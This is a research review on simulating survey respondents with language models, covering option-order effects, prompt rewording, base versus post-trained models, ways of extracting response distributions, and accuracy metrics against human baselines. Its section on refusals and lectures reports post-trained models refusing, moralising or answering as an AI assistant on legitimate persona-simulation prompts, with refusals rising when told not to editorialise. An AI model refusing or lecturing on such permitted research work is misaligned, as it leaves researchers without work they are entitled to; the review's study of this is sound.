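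For 5,000 personas and 20 four-option items, a single order takes 100,000 calls to the model, rotation takes 400,000, and all 24 orders take 2.4 million. An overall result needs only 100,000 calls, because giving each persona one order at random produces the same expected average as using every order. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, shuffled unordered options in this way, along with the questions, the attributes and the persona format. Predicting what a particular person would say requires several orders for that person, because the position of the options may affect a single answer.

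The labels on the options may also affect the answers. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) randomises the order on each call but always labels the options 1 and 2. A preference for "1" therefore can't systematically favour either answer, though other labels might still give different results. The software tool *QSTN* (2025) automatically varies both order and labels. According to *GYROval* (2026), telling the model that the options are in random order does not remove its bias towards certain positions. The paper cites a test in which GPT-4 picked the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and the researchers removed the bias only by averaging over 32 versions of the prompt.

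### Reasoning before answering

A prompt can ask the model to think through the persona's circumstances before it answers. This helps models with mathematics, but the evidence that it helps them imitate survey respondents is weak. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 100 WVS respondents and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion, and found no significant difference from asking directly. On the gender questions, GPT-4o-mini matched the person's exact answer 40% of the time with either prompt. When asked to think first, Llama 4 improved from 33% to 42% on gender but fell from 35% to 32% on politics.

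Ahnert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 32 million simulated answers by ten open models. Requiring the models to write out their reasoning before answering made them slightly worse at predicting individual votes in three election surveys and slightly better on seven Pew questions. Reasoning may still help newer models. Kumagae and Kaneko judged simulated people by their whole set of answers, and more reasoning effort was one of the settings that brought some models closer to real respondents. But no model in any setting did as well as a simple statistical model fitted to the human answers.

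Yu and colleagues suspected that models settle too quickly on one viewpoint, so they devised ClaimSim. For each attribute, such as being Protestant or having little education, the model writes five claims that bear on the question, then summarises them and notes where they conflict. It then answers the question from a prompt containing all the summaries. One answer for a persona with eight attributes takes 49 calls, though researchers can reduce this by reusing the claims for other personas who share an attribute.

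The answers became more varied but not reliably more accurate. On gender, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 40% to 30%. In nine comparisons of response distributions, covering three models and three subjects, ClaimSim came closest to the human answers five times and was furthest from them four times. For half the questions, the claims all took the same side whatever the attribute. For example, the models produced only claims in favour of government video surveillance in public places.

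Simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues are more tightly connected than those of real people, which are only loosely connected. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that backstories, instructions to be diverse and higher temperatures loosen these connections mainly by adding noise, which does not make the simulated people more realistic. When these methods were used with Qwen, the personas' answers to repeated questions were only 33–59% as reliable as those of real people.

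### Rewording questions to get franker answers

People often give interviewers answers that sound respectable, so survey designers use techniques that make it easier to be frank. Chapala and colleagues tested four of these techniques on three models, using the ten ANES 2020 items described earlier. They labelled the socially desirable answer on nine of the items and measured how much more the simulated answers leaned towards it than the human answers did. For an item with unordered options, this desirability gap is the difference between the simulated and human shares choosing that answer. For a scale, it is the difference between the simulated and human averages, divided by the length of the scale. On average, all three models leaned towards the desirable answer more than the human respondents did.

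The first remedy was to replace "what do you think" with a question about what "this respondent" would think and, on some items, to make the wording more neutral. Reverse coding meant reversing a statement's meaning and then flipping the answers back. Priming was an instruction to value logic and evidence over emotion. In the preamble, the model was told that nobody would judge the answers and was asked to be sincere. The table gives the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, and then how much each change increased or reduced it.

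| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third-person question only | −0.064 | +0.029 | −0.043 |
| Third person with neutral wording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reverse coding (six items) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Priming | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Preamble | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

Asking in the third person worked most reliably. It removed about a fifth of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, though it did not help Llama-3.1-70B. The reductions were consistent enough across items that they are unlikely to be due to chance. Priming and the preamble made GPT-4.1-mini reliably worse, perhaps because a request for sincerity makes the question look more like a test, but the researchers did not check this. Reverse coding had a more basic problem, which is that a man working while a woman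 keeps house has no obvious opposite. The researchers' version, in which the two share both jobs, measures something else.

Chapala and colleagues also tried the first remedy in three countries on WVS items, including the choice between the environment and growth. GPT-4.1-mini chose the environment too often in all three. Rewording halved the gap in the Netherlands, from 0.10 to 0.05, but left most of it in Great Britain (0.20 to 0.15) and Germany (0.27 to 0.24). On these items the socially desirable answer is also the more left-wing one, so the remedy may be correcting political bias as much as social desirability bias.

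### Running several wordings and reporting the range

No format or remedy was best for every model, so a researcher can't look up the correct prompt. When a survey covers several countries, the researcher must also choose the language of the prompt. It is safer to write several reasonable prompts before seeing any results, which also prevents anyone from trying wordings until one makes the method look good. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses ten persona prompts per country that differ in wording and sentence order. The researcher should run the same personas through every version and publish the average with the lowest and highest results, for example "54%, with a range of 50% to 58% across ten wordings".

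A larger simulated sample does not narrow this range. Let p be the share choosing an answer, n the total number of simulated answers, m the number of wordings and τ the standard deviation between the results that different wordings would give with unlimited personas. If the wordings are treated as a random draw from all the reasonable ones, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n + τ²/m)

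Only the first term shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose p is one half and τ is two points, a value within the spread Shor and colleagues observed.

| Simulated answers | Wordings | 95% margin from sampling alone | 95% margin including wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 point | 4.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

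Increasing the number of answers from ten thousand to a million multiplies the cost by a hundred and reduces the margin of error by a tenth of a point. Dividing the original ten thousand among ten wordings cuts the margin by more than half at no extra cost. A researcher who reported only the sampling margin for the million answers would be claiming a precision of 0.1 points, even though another sensible wording could easily move the result by two points.

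Measuring the range reliably takes enough personas for each wording. With 1,000 answers each, ten identical prompts would typically differ by about five points from lowest to highest by chance alone, and with 10,000 each, by about 1.5. Running one of the prompts twice shows how much of the range is noise. Randomising the wording for each persona, as Kumagae and Kaneko did, gives a good average but hides the spread unless the researcher records which version produced each answer. The range can also be narrow when the result is wrong, if every wording leads the model to the same wrong answer, as may have happened with GPT-6-sol on housing.

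## Choosing a model and getting percentages out of it

After preparing the personas and prompts, a researcher has to choose a model and a way to turn its output into percentages. Each choice affects the other, because a model that is poor at answering as one person at a time may be good at stating how a whole group would answer.

### Three ways to get a response distribution

In this example, a survey asks, "How would you describe your household's financial situation?" The options are (A) comfortable, (B) a little left over, (C) just enough and (D) not enough. The persona is a Democrat. Among real Democrats, 30% choose A, 40% choose B, 20% choose C and 10% choose D. All the figures are invented.

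One way to get percentages is to read the probabilities the model gives the answer tokens. After a prompt ending in "Answer:", the model might give A a probability of 0.04, B 0.72, C 0.032 and D 0.008. The remaining 0.20 goes to words such as "My" and "I", so the researcher divides each figure by 0.80 and gets 5%, 90%, 4% and 1%. This treats the model's uncertainty about a single answer as if it were the variety of answers among Democrats. It also requires the answer to be the first token, so it fails if the model tends to begin with "My answer is". Ahnert and colleagues point out that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely option can be missing.

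The researcher can instead sample many answers and count them. If each answer is a single letter and the temperature is 1, the counts reproduce the token probabilities, with some sampling error. The results can differ when the model replies in its own words ("We get by, and most months we save a bit") and a second model assigns each reply to an option. The order and labels of the options then can't affect the reply, but the second model may misclassify it. Counting assumes that the randomness between runs can represent the differences between people.

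The last way is to ask the model for the percentages. The researcher asks what share of Democrats would choose each option, and the model writes four numbers that add up to 100. This assumes that the model learned roughly how Democrats answer such questions and can express it in numbers. This method doesn't simulate individual respondents, so the researcher can't read their explanations or see how their answers to two questions are related.

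| Source of the figures | A | B | C | D | Distance from real Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Democrats | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | – |
| Token probabilities | 5% | 90% | 4% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 100 replies in the model's own words | 14% | 62% | 18% | 6% | 0.22 |
| Stated percentages | 25% | 42% | 22% | 11% | 0.05 |

The last column gives the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two response distributions. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Reading token probabilities and counting replies are forms of emulation, while asking the model to state percentages is estimation. Stated percentages also tend to do better in tests of post-trained models, though those from real models are much less accurate than the ones in this example.

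### Describing a distribution and producing one

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first asked a model to simulate flipping a biased coin and gave it the probability of heads in the prompt. The probabilities the model assigned to "H" and "T" were far from those specified in the prompt. The model came much closer when it wrote out a string of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

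They then tested five post-trained models on opinion questions: 100 contentious ones from Pew, 100 from international surveys, and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read some of 235 books. The models had to match the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country. Half of the prompts only named the group, and the other half also showed its real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

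| Model (2024 or earlier) | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

An even split between the options would have scored 0.363. The unadjusted token probabilities scored worse in every model tested, mostly because nearly all the probability was on one or two options. Earlier studies that relied on token probabilities therefore made these models look less informed about public opinion than they were.

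Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. Part of the gap is sampling error, since 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. If sampling error and the model's own error combine roughly like independent errors, sampling error explains most of the gap for GPT-3.5 but less than a third of it for Opus. So even allowing for sampling error, at least some of the models were worse at producing a distribution than at describing it.

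On the Pew and book questions, GPT-4's stated percentages missed by 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers guessing how each group had answered. Beating the crowd workers is a modest achievement, because people are known to be bad at guessing the other party's views, and their guesses wouldn't be accurate enough to publish as a poll. The models also relied on stereotypes. When the prompt only named the group, simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats.

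Ahnert and colleagues asked for percentages for each persona, then averaged them within groups. They found that the advantage over first-token probabilities depends on the survey. Stated percentages reduced the total variation distance by about 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 one, but by only 0.03 for the 2016 US election, which may be chance. The method of reading out the answer may matter less in the US because there are fewer parties to choose from and a person's vote is easy to predict from their party.

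### Base and post-trained models on the same questions

All the models in these two studies were post-trained. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) ran both tasks on base models too. It used base and post-trained versions of three open models (Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B) and 59 four-option questions on economic inequality that Pew had asked in September 2019. The seven conditions were no persona, Democrat, Republican, very liberal, very conservative, upper-income and Protestant.

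For emulation, each model produced 100 free-text replies per item and condition. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for instance, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were instructed to answer as a person with that attribute and ran at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. A judge model assigned each reply to an option, or to none if the reply was unusable. The judge agreed with a human annotator 74% of the time (a kappa of 0.66), so some of the emulation error comes from the judging. For estimation, the models received the options and gave percentages.

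The table averages the errors over the seven conditions. The Wasserstein distances are in places along the four-option scale.

| Model | Emulation, total variation | Estimation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 | 0.703 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.415 | 0.605 |
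| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 | 0.573 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 | 0.643 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.142 | – | 0.267 |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.582 |

The base version was better at emulation in every pair and every condition. The post-trained version was better at estimation in the two larger pairs, and the 7B versions were about equal. The post-trained models' replies were also more repetitive, sharing 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences with one another as the base models' replies did.

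Base models were better emulators, but not good ones. Their average total variation distance was about the same as an even split's, and they beat the even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On the Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20 of 21, so their wrong answers were mostly close to the right ones. For someone who only wants percentages, asking the post-trained Olmo-3-32B for them would have been more accurate (0.185) than running a hundred interviews with its base version (0.274).

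Grief-Albert and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 only on estimation. It had the lowest error of all, 0.142, which means that about 14 in every 100 answers were under the wrong option. Its error was smallest for very liberal Americans (0.119) and largest for very conservative ones (0.174).

The base models also understated the differences between groups, while the post-trained models exaggerated them. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each of the 15 pairs among the six groups. The simulated distance was on average 0.66 to 0.70 times the real one in the base models and 2.0 to 2.2 times in the post-trained ones. At these ratios, a real difference of 20 points would typically become about 14 points in a base model and about 40 in a post-trained one. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups are far apart and which are close, with rank correlations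 of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

The 70% figure for base models is probably too high, because noise inflates the simulated differences between groups. With about 80 usable replies per group and item, two simulated groups with the same evenly spread opinions would appear roughly 0.1 apart by chance.

The study has other limits. The human answers date from 2019, while the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the error may reflect real changes in opinion. The study's subject, economic inequality, divides Americans by party, and the results may not carry over to subjects that don't. Each kind of model also had its own style of prompt, although earlier work by Lutz and colleagues suggests that an interview format alone helps post-trained models only slightly. Most importantly, the largest base model tested had only 32 billion parameters.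 Developers of the strongest models do not release the base versions, so outside researchers cannot check whether the pattern holds for them.

Psychology experiments also suggest that base models emulate people better than post-trained ones. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each person's actual choices. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in nearly every comparison. The gap was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved. The experiments mostly used tasks such as gambling games and word recognition, not opinion surveys, but if opinions follow the same pattern, a newer chatbot won't necessarily simulate respondents better.

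### Refusals, lectures and missing hostility

Average errors don't show how a model fails. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families. In the first study, each prompt named a group the persona belonged to and a group the persona liked, disliked or felt neutral about, and the model had to complete the persona's opinion. One persona, for example, was a gay person who dislikes straight people. The 12 models each completed prompts for 450 combinations, and GPT-4o classified the 5,400 replies.

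Given the same unfinished sentence as the base models, the post-trained models moralised in about 40% of replies and spoke as an AI assistant in about two-thirds. The base models did each in about 1% of replies or fewer. Telling the post-trained models not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant cut the assistant commentary to just under a quarter but increased refusals. Even then, they expressed the attitude in the prompt about 20 percentage points less often than the base models, which did so nearly 80% of the time.

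Most of the difference was in negative replies. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with 9% of the post-trained models'. A survey simulated with these post-trained models would therefore underestimate prejudice. When the researchers asked about cargo shorts instead, the differences were much smaller, and the post-trained models were slightly more likely to give an opinion.

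The second study had human answers to compare with. The models took on the profiles of 1,322 Americans and listed four words to describe each party's supporters, as in the GPT-3 study. Here the post-trained models followed the format much better. Most of the base models wrote the four words and then continued with more facts about the persona or another task. Refusals almost disappeared in both the base and post-trained models.

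Neither version matched the human lists consistently. The base models were too negative and the post-trained models were too positive. Post-training brought the use of group identities (such as race or religion) closer to the human level but moved the share of extreme descriptions further from it. Real respondents and base models were harsher about Republicans than about Democrats, and post-training removed much of that difference. Post-training also made the writer's party easier to guess in most models, bringing them closer to real people on that measure. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither version is better for every study.

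### Two explanations

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as one character playing another. They draw on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a base model learns to simulate the many kinds of people and characters in its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a model told to answer as a Democrat gives a helpful assistant's impression of a Democrat. A hundred such answers would resemble one another and rely on the group's best-known traits. A request for percentages would instead be a factual question, which the assistant was trained to answer. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account describes AI assistants, and they did not test it on surveys.

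A simpler explanation is that post-training makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer, much as lowering the temperature does. This can also explain exaggerated differences between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another favour a policy. At a temperature of 0.5, these shares become 69% and 31%, and the difference nearly doubles from 20 points to 38. Percentages that the model states directly can still be accurate, even if it writes the same numbers every time.

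However, if both groups lean the same way, with shares of 90% and 70%, the same temperature turns these into 99% and 84%, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to 14. Narrowing should therefore exaggerate differences where groups favour opposite answers and compress them where groups agree, whereas an assistant imitating stereotypes might exaggerate both. Grief-Albert and colleagues give only the average ratio across items, but their data would allow a check for this pattern.

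If post-training only narrowed the probabilities, raising the temperature should undo the damage by flattening them again. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, this undid much of the damage for GPT-4, reducing its error from 0.550 to 0.273. It barely helped Llama 3, but extreme flattening would have reduced that model's error at least to 0.363, the error of an even split, so the temperature they used may have been a poor choice. In the 2026 study, a temperature of 1.5 did not fix the repetitive replies.

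Stronger evidence that post-training does more than narrow the distribution of answers comes from cases where the most likely answer changes, since narrowing alone would leave the same answer on top. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also picked people's actual choices less often, which narrowing alone would not cause. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used WVS items from 12 countries to test Llama 3.1 70B at different stages of its training, always taking the most likely answer. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 1.22 times the human one in the base version, but only 0.59 times after the first stage of post-training, which used examples of instructions and good replies. The top answers must have changed, though the switch from a plain text prompt to a chat prompt may have contributed. In two models that Ziaei trained further on survey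 answers, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 hardly restored any spread.

Post-training therefore changes the top answer as well as narrowing the output, at least in these models. But that doesn't establish that an assistant character is responsible. Training could instead, for example, teach the model to prefer inoffensive opinions whichever persona it is given.

Researchers can test the character account directly only by looking at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had a model reflect on the same conversations as the user and as the assistant, and took the average difference in its activations. This difference pointed moderately away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they tested, such as being cooperative. Adding it to the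 activations made the model's messages shorter and more casual, like those of real users, but also exaggerated users' behaviour and could override their individual profiles. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction in the activations learned from the Assistant's preferences between tasks also controls the choices of six other personas. Pushing the activations along it moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%.

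Both results fit the idea that other characters share machinery with the Assistant. But the personas were chatbot users or types such as "evil" and "contrarian", not demographic groups, and a base model might already share this machinery between characters. A more decisive experiment would use demographic personas in matched base and post-trained models. The character account would have strong support if weakening the assistant direction restored a realistic spread of answers and realistic group differences, and flattening the probabilities did not. If flattening worked equally well, the character account would not be needed to explain the results.

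Knowing the stage of training at which the variety disappears would help in designing such an experiment, but the stage differs between models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), one line of Olmo models loses variety mainly during training on example replies, and another during training on which of two replies people prefer. That study used tasks such as summarising and coding, so the stage could differ for opinions.

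### Which model and method to use

The choice depends on what the researcher needs from the simulation.

| Purpose | Model | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages for a population or group | The strongest post-trained model available | Ask for the percentages |
| One answer for each person in a dataset | A large post-trained model | Restrict the output to the valid options |
| Varied replies in people's own words | A base model | Continue an interview many times |
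| Hostile or socially unacceptable opinions | A base model | Continue a first-person text, then discard unusable replies |
| Replies in a strict format | A post-trained model | Give an explicit instruction |

Ahnert and colleagues recommend restricting the model's output to the valid options when simulating individual answers. In their three election surveys, this predicted people's votes much better than first-token probabilities did, though it made no clear difference on the Pew questions. They advise against using token probabilities at all with post-trained models.

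Researchers who need individual answers with a realistic spread can also combine the methods, as Meister and colleagues suggest, by asking a post-trained model for the percentages and drawing the answers with an ordinary random number generator. In the example at the start of this section, the generator would assign A to 25% of the simulated Democrats, B to 42%, and so on. But if it draws the answer to each question separately, a simulated person's answers will be related only through the attributes in the persona. Someone who says money is short will be no more likely to worry about rent than other Democrats with the same profile.

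These recommendations rest mostly on studies of open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and each study has large exceptions, so a researcher should test several models on the actual task. Lyman and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap trial that needs no human data, to see whether a model refuses, lectures or ignores the format. For models that pass, they recommend collecting at least a small sample of human answers to compare with the simulated ones.

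## Measuring the match with human answers

A simulation can match human answers exactly on one measure and badly on another, so a researcher's judgment of it depends on which measure they use.

### Comparing two response distributions

Suppose an item has four options, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (4), and that 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of people choose them, in that order. The table compares these shares with three invented estimates. One has no extreme answers, one overstates agreement, and one is an even split, which requires no model.

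| | Shares | Mean | Variance | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20/30/30/20 | 2.5 | 1.05 | – | – | – |
| No extreme answers | 0/50/50/0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20 points |
| Too much agreement | 0/10/50/40 | 3.3 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 20 points |
| Even split | 25/25/25/25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 points |

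If p(k) is the human share for option k and q(k) the simulated share, the total variation distance is ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|. It ignores the order of the options, so the first two estimates get the same score, although the second is further from what people said.

The Wasserstein distance also counts how many places along the scale the simulated answers would have to move to match the human ones. It equals Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of human and simulated answers at or below option k. Some studies divide this sum by the length of the scale, which here would change 0.40 to 0.13. The distance treats every step on the scale as equally large, and it isn't meaningful for unordered options such as a list of parties. It also doesn't show whether answers have shifted in one direction or bunched in the middle.

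The mean absolute error is the average of |p(k) − q(k)| across the answer options, in percentage points. Pollsters find it easy to read, but for a given total variation distance, it shrinks as the number of options grows. A distance of 0.40 gives an error of 40 points on a yes-or-no question, 20 points with four options and 8 points with ten.

An average error can also hide missing answers. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) gave lists of options to panels of up to 500 personas, who could tick more than one. On a list of 13 life events, two of the five models produced no personas who had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real Americans. The mean absolute errors on that list, between 8.8 and 11.8 points, don't reveal this gap. A researcher can find such empty options without human data.

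The first estimate in the table has the right mean, but its variance is 0.25 instead of 1.05, a ratio of 0.24. A ratio below one means the simulated answers are less spread out than the human ones. Some papers report the ratio of standard deviations, which is 0.49 for the same answers, so readers need to check which ratio a paper uses. Neither ratio shows whether the answers are in the right place on the scale.

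### Comparing groups and individuals

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other favour a policy. Model A gives every persona its group's majority answer. Model B splits its answers evenly, regardless of persona. Model C draws each persona's answer at random, using the group's real shares.

| | Overall share in favour | Error within each group | Gap between groups | Gap ratio | Agreement with individuals | Cohen's kappa |
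|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | – | 20 points | – | – | – |
| Model A | 50% | 40 points | 100 points | 5 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Model B | 50% | 10 points | 0 points | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Model C | 50% | 0 points | 20 points | 1 | 52% | 0.04 |

All three models get the overall result and variance exactly right. In model A, the excessive gap between groups exactly offsets the lack of disagreement within them. Detecting loss of spread therefore also requires calculating the variance ratio within each group.

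The gap ratio is the simulated difference between groups divided by the real one. Values above one mean exaggeration and values below one mean compression. The ratio doesn't measure level, so a model that puts both groups 30 points too low can still have a ratio of one. It is also unstable when the real gap is small. If the real gap is one point and the simulated gap is five, the ratio is the same as model A's, though the error is four points instead of 80.

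Cohen's kappa is (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of individuals whose simulated and real answers agree and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from the overall share of each answer. For model A this is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. Ordinary kappa treats a near miss on a scale the same as a large one. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), which simulated answers about disaster preparedness, used a weighted kappa that penalises larger misses more. It also reported the average error in scale points and the share of simulated answers within one point of the real one.

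Model C reproduces both groups' distributions of answers perfectly, but model A has a higher kappa because always guessing a group's most common answer gets more individuals right. Choosing a model by kappa or accuracy on individuals can therefore favour models that exaggerate group differences, so these measures are suitable for predicting individuals' answers but not for simulating a poll.

### What a simulation has to beat

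A total variation distance of 0.15 might be excellent or poor, depending on how well simpler methods do on the same items. The crudest of these baselines gives every option an equal share. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built this comparison into a score:

S = 100 × (1 − distance of the model from people / distance of an even split from people)

Both distances are total variation distances. A perfect match scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything worse than an even split scores below zero. The estimate without extreme answers would score −300, because its distance is four times that of an even split. In the benchmark, the researchers average the denominator, the even split's distance, over a whole dataset, because it would be zero wherever people split evenly. Across 20 datasets of surveys and behavioural experiments, the best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored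 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Much stronger models have come out since that test in October 2025. An even split is also easy to beat on items where nearly everyone gives the same answer.

For subgroups, a harder baseline is the survey average, which applies the overall result to every group. A simulation that does worse than this baseline is less accurate than ignoring the subgroups altogether. Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow groups of Americans, each defined by gender, age, region and education. The national figures missed these results by 7.00 points on average, while the personas missed by 7.65, even with the better of the two answer formats tested for each. In thirty further groups, the national figures missed by 4.85 points, compared with 5.09 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 6.08 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

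Another useful comparison is with the same model without personas. When Doudkin asked each model directly what percentage of the population would choose each option, the average error was 6.27 points. When personas chose options themselves, the error was 12.39 points, and they did worse than the direct question in all nine comparisons. Personas that gave a probability for each option had an error of 5.34 points once the probabilities respected the survey's limit on the number of answers, but they beat the direct question in only four of the nine comparisons. A close match with a national result is therefore weak evidence that the personas contributed anything. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels, but these findings count against the way sellers usually validate them.

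For predicting individuals' answers, the natural baseline is a regression or lookup table that uses the attributes in the persona. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, fitted several of these to half of the respondents in each of two surveys and tested them on people from the other half. The surveys were the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, and the WVS in 63 countries. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's exact answer.

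| Method | GSS, 10 items | WVS, 16 items |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among people with similar attributes | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best of four language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 58.9% | 27.7% |

A logistic regression reached 62.2% on the GSS. The 11-point deficit on the WVS is partly due to its long scales, on which a model's answer can be close without being exactly right. The best model's average error was 1.83 scale points, only slightly worse than the lookup table's 1.74.

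Results on the European Social Survey are similar. *Answering the persona, not the person* matched 14,000 personas to real respondents in 28 countries and compared the two sets of answers to 15 attitude questions. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini had correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with the respondents' answers. A statistical model fitted to the human answers, using the same attributes, reached 0.44. Even the fitted model's predictions are far from perfect, because people with the same profile disagree.

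All these baselines need human answers to the item, so a model that scores below one can still be useful for a question nobody has asked. But the lower score shows that the attributes contain information the model didn't use.

### A second human sample as the ceiling

At best, a simulation can be expected to match a survey as well as a second survey of the same population would. In the four-option example, two random samples of 1,000 people would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.03 on average. With 100 people in each sample, as in many subgroups, the average distance is about 0.10. The true shares are just as far from an even split, so a test with so few people can barely distinguish a perfect simulation from one that always predicts an even split.

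Researchers usually estimate this ceiling by splitting a survey at random and comparing the halves. Bang and colleagues did this for the gap between Democrats and Republicans in three US surveys. The gap in one human sample was 0.98 to 1.09 times the gap in another. For the three models they tested, the simulated gap was 1.39 to 2.23 times the real one, so chance cannot explain the exaggeration.

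How consistently people answer the same question twice limits how accurately a model can predict individual answers. In one of those surveys, respondents answered again after ten days, and 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. Some respondents had presumably changed their minds, while others may have answered carelessly. Either way, a model that predicted every first answer correctly would still get some of the second ones wrong.

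### A test on Taiwanese voters

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with baselines on the same individuals, using a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. The models received each respondent's answers to 28 questions and five background facts, including party. They then predicted the respondent's answers to 14 other questions, each related to at least one of the 28. For example, the models predicted how much a person cared about the presidential election after reading whether that person had voted and how closely they had followed the campaign.

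| Method | Exact answers | Average error in scale points | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% | – | – |
| Logistic regression, background facts only | 47.0% | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 1.29 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Random forest, background facts and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.95 | 0.72 |

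The random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, learned from about 960 other respondents. Ku and colleagues stress that Qwen3.5 reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy without any such training. But the prompt included the overall response distribution for each question, so a model could have scored 46.6% by repeating the most common answer. Qwen3.5 beat that baseline by 5.5 points, just under half of the random forest's 11.7-point gain, while Gemma 3 beat it by only one point.

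Predictions from the background facts alone were barely better than always guessing the most common answer, so a short persona would have given any method little help in predicting answers here. The 28 earlier answers supplied most of the useful information.

Accuracy also varied widely by subject. On a question about which party would do most to improve welfare, the models averaged 67.2% and the random forest 66.3%. On a question with an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China, the models averaged 23.3% and the random forest 56.1%. Safety training might make models hedge on such a sensitive question, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the researchers removed the models' tendency to refuse, Gemma 3's accuracy on the question rose from 12.0% to 18.5%, but gpt-oss's fell from 28.2% to 18.6%.

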